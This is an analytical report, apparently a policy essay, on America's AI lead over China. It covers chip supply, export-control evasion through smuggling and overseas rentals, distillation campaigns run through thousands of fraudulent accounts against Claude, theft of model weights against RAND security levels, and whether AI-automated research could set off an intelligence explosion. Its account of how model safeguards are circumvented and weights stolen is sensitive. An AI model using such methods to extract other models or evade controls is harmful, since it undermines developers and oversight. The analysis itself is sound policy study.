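Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of seven months. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a seven-month lead corresponds to having 4.5 times as much of it, and if growth is fivefold, only 2.6 times as much. But the spending comparison suggests that leading American companies have more than ten times the compute of some well-known Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of at least 11 months at 13-fold growth. The measured lag is shorter than that, so Chinese companies are doing better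 than their chip budgets would suggest.

This is partly because Chinese companies copy American methods and train on American models' outputs, and partly because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, which leaves them a smaller advantage in research and training. The biggest Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, may also have much more compute than MiniMax or Zhipu. The formula is still useful for judging how much a change in chip supply might matter, but a forecast based on chips alone would probably overstate the lead.

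### Why China can't make enough chips

Chip factories print circuits on silicon wafers with light. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China can't buy. SMIC, China's main producer of advanced chips, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes each wafer several times to make finer patterns. In 2022 it reached the 7-nanometre generation of chips this way, which CSIS says was well beyond what experts had thought possible.

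Many of the resulting chips don't work. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's reported yield, the share of chips that work, below 50 percent, against 90 percent for the same generation at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. SMIC therefore needs at least 1.8 times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. Huawei's designs also need more silicon for the same performance. The AI Futures Project estimates that a large Huawei system used about twice the wafer and memory area of the Nvidia server it was meant to match, even though Huawei used Taiwanese wafers and Korean memory.

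AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, estimates that China's leading memory company, CXMT, is three to four years behind the global leaders and that Chinese processor manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC.

Memory probably limits China's output of AI chips more than processor manufacturing does at present. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. In the firm's baseline forecast, Huawei's AI processors would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. So China may be able to make many more processors than it can equip with memory.

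Huawei's past sales make Chinese manufacturing look stronger than it was. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that, after the controls began, TSMC made over two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) that reached Huawei through shell companies. TSMC has since stopped supplying the Chinese firm that ordered chips matching Huawei's.

Individual Chinese chips have also fallen further behind. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that Nvidia's best chip was three times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap had narrowed since 2018. By late 2026, Tom's Hardware was comparing Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT, at 2 petaflops, with Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 petaflops on dense workloads, more than 17 times as much. The two comparisons aren't quite alike, because the first used 16-bit arithmetic and Huawei's newer figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. Rubin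 can also move data to and from memory about five times as fast as the 950DT.

Software also makes Huawei's chips harder to use. Nvidia's programming tools had a 12-year head start on Huawei's, which developers describe as unstable and poorly documented. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips and failed. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek has since been moving its software to Huawei's system, so the software obstacle may shrink before the manufacturing ones do.

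Forecasters don't expect China to become self-sufficient by 2029. The AI Futures Project expects it in 2030 at the earliest, and between 2035 and 2040 if the United States and its allies strictly control chipmaking equipment and components. Blablová and Rahman expect China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. CSIS describes the main evidence against these forecasts, Huawei's reported plan to make 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV technology in 2026 and produce them in volume in 2027. But CEIAS thinks China's partly built EUV prototypes are most likely far from reliable.

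TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market this year. That figure measures independence from foreign suppliers, and a country can reach such a high share by keeping foreign chips out, even while its companies have far fewer chips than they want.

### Licensed, smuggled and rented chips

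Chinese companies can get American chips with Washington's permission. In January 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that would let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* calculates that this could mean as many as two million chips. The H200 is a powerful chip from the generation before the newest, with about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C.

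Sales on that scale would matter more than anything Chinese factories are likely to achieve by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress thinks unrestricted sales would cut the American advantage in compute made in 2026 from at least 21 times to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending partly on how many chips China bought.

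Beijing was the main reason Nvidia's H200 chips didn't reach China. Chinese customs officers were told to block them, according to the newsletter AI Central, and Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. The American licences required the chips to stay inside China, so no buyer could satisfy both governments. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. By August there were reports that Beijing might relent, but TrendForce still considered shipments highly uncertain. The United States has in effect been relying on China's import policy to protect part of its lead.

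Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but the lower end is well supported, because indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000. In one case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

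The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls on chips, has a budget of only about $200 million. The AI Futures Project says a few hundred million dollars more for enforcement could decide the AI race. That is too strong, since smuggling is only one of several ways around the controls, but the extra money would be small compared with what American companies spend on chips.

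Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and, for a time, apparently legal. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule didn't expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and rented out their use. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

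BIS tightened the rule in November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the official measure of a chip's power. That is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, less than 1 percent of a 100,000-chip training cluster. The rule also covers chips already installed and extends the licence requirement to shipments to Brazil and the four countries above.

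The new rule is weaker than a ban. Officials will consider applications case by case, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, and existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule's legal basis is also open to doubt. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and it had asked Congress for a law giving it power over such rentals. The House passed such a bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The official announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with directing the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was divided.

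Early reports suggest the chip rule will hurt Chinese AI developers. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but has not done so. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, attributes the delay so far partly to American safeguards against distillation. The chip rule came too late to explain much of the delay, but one source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

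Moonshot is more exposed, because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. The company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. The backward-looking gap widens by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out. A company that releases every 12 months instead of every six would therefore trail by about three months more on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. America's lead over China as a whole would grow by less, since other Chinese companies would release models in between.

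Chinese companies are already adapting. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe, although the new rule applies there too. SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, a Korean report from late November, says that MiniMax plans to adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster, and that Alibaba's chief executive says domestic chips will support all of its training. If companies succeed in switching to domestic chips, they will depend less on American policy but will compete for the same limited Chinese supply.

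### Electricity, money, researchers and Taiwan

China can build power stations faster than it can build AI chips. Cheap electricity lets its data centres use inefficient chips such as Huawei's 910C, which by Blablová and Rahman's figures uses about twice as much power per calculation as Nvidia's B200. But electricity doesn't help a data centre that can't get chips. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power for its larger stock of chips through 2028, and thinks China's energy advantage would matter more in the 2030s.

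The United States has a funding advantage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, as The Next Web (2026) reports. These figures leave out Chinese state funding, which is large. Even so, Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said limited capital, as well as export controls, holds Chinese laboratories back. Selling chips to China would not by itself remove the limit on capital.

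The two countries are closer in research talent. Chan noted that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at some leading AI conferences in 2022. China also graduates twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States. America has long made up the difference through immigration, but the AI Index finds that the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. This drop is in new arrivals and mostly doesn't affect the researchers who came earlier, so the damage would build up over years.

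The AI Futures Project doubts that even two to four times as many good researchers would make up for China's shortage of chips, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. It points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. This argument is a reasonable guide to the next three years, but less so if a breakthrough makes large amounts of compute unnecessary. CSIS expects China to look for such a breakthrough.

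The American advantage also depends on factories that the United States doesn't control. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips at its plants in Taiwan. If a war or blockade stopped production there, Nvidia would lose most of its supply, while China's SMIC could keep making chips. American companies would keep their existing chips, and China would need many years to match them at Huawei's present rate of production, but the American advantage would stop growing.

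### What could change by 2029

Chinese chipmaking is unlikely to end the lead by 2029. To do so, Huawei would have to increase its output many times faster than Nvidia and make more memory, all with inferior machines. CSIS and the AI Futures Project both expect China to still be short of chips in 2028 and 2029, but they disagree about what happens after that. CSIS expects China to struggle more around 2030, as a single frontier model comes to need millions of chips, while the AI Futures Project expects better Chinese factories to close the gap in the 2030s.

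Governments could change the lead much sooner. If Washington kept H200 sales open and Beijing let the chips in, Chinese companies could import the equivalent of several years of domestic production in one year. If Beijing pooled its chips as in the AI Futures scenario, the leading American company would have no more than twice the Chinese project's compute, and the formula would give a lead of only two to five months. Pooling would be hard to organise, because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance would have to give up chips their own businesses need.

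Strict enforcement would have the opposite effect, though not at once, because China would keep the chips it has already bought or smuggled. Those chips would gradually lose their value as American companies installed newer ones. If the November rule survives and officials grant few licences, most of its effect on Chinese models should appear from mid-2027.

If present policies continue, America seems most likely to keep a lead of about six months to a year through 2029. The lead could fall to about three months if large chip sales to China resumed or China pooled its compute. China could reach parity, but that would probably require an algorithmic surprise or much more successful copying.

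Anthropic is more optimistic and thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against both evasion of chip controls and distillation. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At that ratio, the formula gives a 12-month lead only if effective compute grows no more than 11-fold a year, and a 24-month lead only if it grows about 3.3-fold. Chinese companies would also have to stop benefiting from American algorithms, and they have never stopped for long.

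## How much of the lead is lost to copying and theft?

If Chinese companies could learn nothing from American ones, their best models would probably trail by 10 to 13 months instead of six or seven. Most of the difference comes from distillation, but nobody has measured its effect directly.

A follower can read a leader's papers, hire its staff, build on any models whose weights the leader publishes, distil its closed models, or steal its secrets or a finished model. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It adds that followers can also gain without copying, because leading companies pay a premium for new datasets and for the practice environments in which models learn skills, and suppliers often sell the same products to others much more cheaply some months later.

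### Who gains most from a shared idea

In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. Such companies can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods or use the leaders' models. Ho judges each route by whether it helps companies with little compute more than companies with a lot, because doubling both sides' efficiency would leave a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

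He doubts that companies with fewer chips have an advantage in invention. Scarcity does push researchers toward methods that use less compute, and DeepSeek has produced several. But experiments also take chips, and some of the best ideas, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute as training runs get larger. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for differences in prices.

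Reproducing a method is easier than inventing it. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team built a similar system that scored 80.3 percent on a common measure, compared with AlphaFold's 90.2 percent. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, several companies released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

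Ho still doubts that such copying can make up for a tenfold difference. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't rely on copying alone. American developers also get ideas from Chinese ones, especially when the Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

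A follower also benefits from waiting, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls quickly. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that it falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the method of averaging, and expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year. At 20-fold, a company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about 11 months without buying more chips. At 60-fold, it would need about eight months. These rates probably include some of the effect of distillation, since some of the models that needed less compute were trained using stronger ones.

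### What distillation adds

American companies now teach their models many skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that reinforcement learning and related techniques use more than half of American companies' compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A rival can avoid much of the trial and error by training its model to imitate answers from a model that already has the skill.

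DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence of how well this works. It used about 800,000 examples to pass on the abilities of R1, its reasoning model, to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI lists their scores on AIME (a hard school mathematics competition), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
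|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. The 32-billion-parameter model kept 97 percent of R1's score on MATH and 87 percent on GPQA. The smallest model did well on MATH, but its 33.8 percent on GPQA is not far above the 25 percent that guessing among four answers would give. Distillation evidently passes on skill at standard mathematics problems more easily than broad scientific knowledge. One small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples, according to Hindustan Times.

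Ho found that distillation could replace at least a hundred times as much pre-training compute on MATH, but only several times as much on GPQA. He expects a several-fold gain across a broad range of abilities, probably less than tenfold, though the evidence for that is patchy. For instance, the Allen Institute for AI used distillation as one of several techniques in training Olmo 3. The model beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but nobody knows how much of that saving came from distillation.

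A company doesn't need much data to copy a model. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged around 5,000 tokens each, or about four billion in total. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the result also depends on how much compute the copier has for training, so a shortage of chips limits copying as well as original work.

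### How many months is it worth?

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of the American lead, ChinaTalk reports. The institute starts from an estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Past growth in capability with compute suggests that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute bases its estimate of how much distillation recovers on evidence such as the R1 experiments.

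Under the compute formula, cutting a lead from 13 months to 6.5 is equivalent to cutting a 16-fold compute advantage to fourfold. Distillation would then be equivalent to quadrupling effective compute, which agrees with Ho's "several-fold". But both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than if they were independent.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would trail by 13 to 14 months if it couldn't follow the United States at all, and that copying of every kind probably shortens the lag by somewhat more than 6.5 months. It adds about two months to the measured lag to account for finished models that American companies haven't released. That adjustment could mean copying has a smaller effect. If China's true lag is nine months, and the difference in compute alone would make it 13, copying shortens the lag by only four months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology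 & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

Some researchers think such figures are much too high. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that companies use distilled data mostly to get a model started, and that the big improvements come later, when the model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a model could learn to reason this way without any starting examples, though less efficiently. Beren thinks the hard part is building good practice environments, which every company has to do for itself. He adds that American companies pay experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, and that Chinese companies could hire their own experts if they lost access to American models. Chan also told Congress that distillation can improve a model only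 to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress.

Imitation can't replace practice, as Beren and Ho both say, but a company can also use a rival's model during practice. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that a strong model can grade a weaker one's attempts at tasks that are hard to check, such as translating a large program into another language. A model with a better start also solves more practice problems, so it has more successes to learn from. Hiring experts instead would be slower and more expensive, as Beren says.

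A proper test of how much distillation helps would require training the same large Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software and science than in abstract puzzles, but that could be because developers distilled those skills or just because they prioritized commercially valuable ones.

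The most useful evidence may come from ByteDance, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. ByteDance has less reason than most companies to save money, yet it evidently found distillation hard to replace. One company's experience can't give a figure for a whole country, but it is evidence that the effect isn't trivial. Distillation probably gains China between three and six months, and the Institute for Progress's estimate is near the top of the plausible range.

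### Campaigns, denials and countermeasures

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

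The reported scale of distillation grew over the year. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, ChinaTalk reports, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese firms. OpenAI and Google have also reported campaigns. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that all three companies consider such campaigns a breach of their terms of service.

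Outsiders can't check how Anthropic decided which exchanges were distillation, and the company wants Washington to act against its competitors. Still, CNAS reasonably argues that these skilled companies, in a very competitive market, would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them.

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the accusations to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026), in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that American politicians want to stigmatise Chinese AI and justify more sanctions. A Fudan University article, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation*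 (2026), calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. That is true, but the American complaint is about training on a rival's model without permission. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reports that the South China Morning Post found Thinking Machines had used several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for Inkling.

The director of the White House science office said that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, but published no proof. According to the blogger ignacyr, in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the two models were released only 37 days apart, which was too little time to train such a model. The short gap makes it unlikely that K3 learned mainly from Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have used Fable's outputs in a late round of training, or older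 Claude models earlier on.

Chinese companies also differ from one another. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, by a writer who visited most of the leading laboratories, objects to treating three accused companies as representative of the whole country. Anthropic has since accused others, but ByteDance's ban shows that the objection is still partly right.

American companies have responded by hiding their models' full reasoning from customers and improving their detection of distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says testers trying to recover the hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. These are the companies' assessments of their own safeguards, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Anthropic seems to take the problem seriously,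 since its measures may cost 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

Even a 90 percent cut may not be enough, because it would reduce 180 million messages to 18 million, slightly more than the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99 percent cut would leave fewer than two million. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. Coding is hard to protect this way because customers have to see the programs they ask for, and ChinaTalk thinks coding is where Chinese companies have copied most and come closest to the American frontier. If the safeguards hold and distillation is worth as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, China's lag should grow noticeably during 2027.

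### Stealing the model itself

A trained model is a set of files. A model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, would take up 500 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary disk. Anyone who copied the files would immediately have all of the model's abilities, even if the company had never released it.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the kinds of attacker a company could probably stop.

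| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations |

If transformative AI seemed close, China's intelligence services would probably make stealing it their highest priority, so a company would need SL5 security to be reasonably safe.

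Leading companies have given little sign that they are near that level. Anthropic designed the security standard it put into effect in May 2025 to stop most criminals and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. CNAS says American developers have since invested heavily in protecting weights. There is little public evidence of how well this has worked, partly because companies have good reason not to disclose their weaknesses. The better-known failures date from 2023, when a hacker stole details of OpenAI's AI work and someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. Until there is better evidence, Washington should assume that a determined state could steal a frontier model.

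Whoever stole an American model would still need chips to run it. Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that America's larger stock of chips would remain an advantage even if the two countries' models were equally good. If both used the same model and the same share of their chips to run it, a country with 16 times the compute could run 16 times as many copies. The extra copies would matter most for work that needs many of them, such as research or running an economy, and much less for a few important hacking operations.

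A thief who took a model's weights would also still lack the training data, practice environments, records of failed experiments and engineers who know why the successful ones worked, all of which help to build the next model. A single theft would erase China's lag that day, but the lag would grow again as American companies improved their models. China could slow that growth by training the stolen model further or by using it to generate unlimited training data. Permanent access to a company's network would be much worse for the United States. If a spy copied the best American model every six months, China would trail by only three months on average, even if it made no progress of its own.

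### Can any lead last?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that American policymakers are giving up safety rules in return for speed. That trade makes sense only if a temporary burst of speed produces a lasting gap that rivals can't quickly close or leapfrog. Abiri calls this the durable lead assumption and rejects it because he thinks AI spreads too fast for such a gap to last.

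His main evidence is that the gap in scores between American and Chinese models shrank. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MATH, the lead fell from 24.3 points to 1.6 during 2024, but it had to shrink as both sides approached full marks. At the same rate of decline, the Arena gap would have closed by about May 2025, but on broader measures Chinese models were still six or seven months behind in late 2026.

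Abiri also points to falling costs. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years, and DeepSeek reported spending $6 million on a training run comparable to one that cost its American rivals about $100 million. He concedes that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher. The larger problem, by Ho's test, is that cheaper computing also helps American companies, which have more chips to use. His points about open research and the movement of staff have the same problem.

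He cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But patents don't show whether a company can make enough chips, and Huawei still can't make enough.

Abiri is more convincing about any particular advantage. China has usually matched each new American model within a year or so, and the lead has lasted because American companies kept releasing better ones. Any speed gained from deregulation would probably be partly lost in the same way, since faster American progress gives Chinese companies better models to copy. If Chinese companies recovered half of the gain, as the Institute for Progress estimate implies, a hypothetical three months gained by dropping safety rules would add about six weeks to the lead.

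Copying is much less likely to let China overtake the United States. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares distillation with the Soviet Union's copying of American chips, which kept it permanently behind. Zhang said ByteDance banned distillation because it could at best keep closing the gap. Chinese companies that give up distillation may fall further behind for a time, but they would also have to develop the skills they need to overtake American companies.

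## If AI does AI research, does the lead grow or close?

So far, people have directed the research behind the American lead. If AI systems took over that work and progress became 25 times as fast, the lead could grow into a capability gap equal to more than 14 years of ordinary progress, or shrink to about two weeks. The outcome would depend mostly on whether Chinese companies sped up at the same time.

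### How the loop works

A software intelligence explosion would start once AI systems could do the whole job of an AI researcher, from proposing ideas to writing code, running experiments and judging the results. A company could then run many thousands of copies of these systems to find better algorithms. Those algorithms would let the same chips run more copies or more capable ones, which would find further improvements. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat this software loop as the classic case. Their other two loops involve better chip designs and greater chip production, so they also depend on factories.

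Progress accelerates only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when a given result takes half as much compute, and let *E* be research effort. Then

rate of improvement in *A* = *E*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

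The exponent *λ* measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at once, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. The return to research is *r* = *λ*/*β*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. *E* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). That rate increases as software improves only if *λ* is larger than *β*. This is the same as *r* being above 1, which means each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software quality.

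For example, suppose *λ* is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, the next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 0.5, the next three take 24, 48 and 96 months, so progress keeps slowing.

Nobody knows whether the true value is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges ran from below 1 to above 1, and their measures of research inputs and outputs were poor. Cunningham and colleagues get a value of about 1 by comparing growth rates, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing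 returns. But in older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research.

### What could slow it down

The simple model leaves out experiments, which take compute. In a calculation by the AI Futures Project, AI multiplies a company's research talent by 1,000, and each AI researcher is as productive as the best human ones. Progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because the new researchers share the same chips to test their ideas. These figures imply that the pace of research grows slightly more slowly than the square root of the talent.

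Whether the lead grows or closes depends heavily on whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck argument that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs need less compute, so researchers can test more ideas each year with a fixed stock of chips. This is true for experiments of a given size, but it helps less if researchers have to test new ideas at the scale of the latest models, which keep getting bigger.

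AI may also speed up some parts of the work but not others. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute. If AI lets one step run on a hundredth of the compute but can't improve the other, total efficiency only about doubles. Some steps also have natural limits. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that could end long before AI reached any general limit.

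The time it takes to build each new model is another constraint. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) accounts for the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it makes possible. If every gain produces another gain twice as large, and each cycle takes six months, the advantage can't double more often than every six months, however much research the company does. A seven-month lead would then be little more than one cycle. To sustain a 25-fold speedup in progress, companies would also have to train and test new models much faster than they do today.

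### How much research AI does now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people wrote the code for Claude themselves until 2023, then used chatbots to produce short snippets, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for 2025 Claude models.

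In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Despite the increase, the company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. If the AI-led work took no time and people did the remaining 74 percent at their old speed, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, AI would have to lead half the work to double the pace, and 96 percent to speed it up 25-fold. The calculation is crude, because AI also helps with the work that people lead and lets companies try projects they would otherwise have skipped. But it shows why a company could hand over much of its research to AI without speeding up dramatically, and why most of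 the acceleration might come when AI leads nearly all the work.

OpenAI's researchers are also using AI much more. The median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from about $50 a day in April 2026 to $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but they don't measure how much faster the research is going.

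Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They look at how much researchers gain from better models, and no longer assume that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the return to research is 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for the acceleration to continue, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

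To estimate the actual figure, the economists start in February 2025, when studies had found no conclusive benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Since then, Claude's score had risen by 16 points and Anthropic staff had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which comes to about 9 percent per point, compounded. The economists conclude that the loops appear to be strengthening but are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

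That conclusion could easily be wrong. The economists think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were 1.4-fold to twofold, the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, research effort would rise by only 2 to 4 percent per point. But the 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain, since it depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The economists also cite an estimate by Ho that it rises tenfold. With that figure, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so even 9 percent would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

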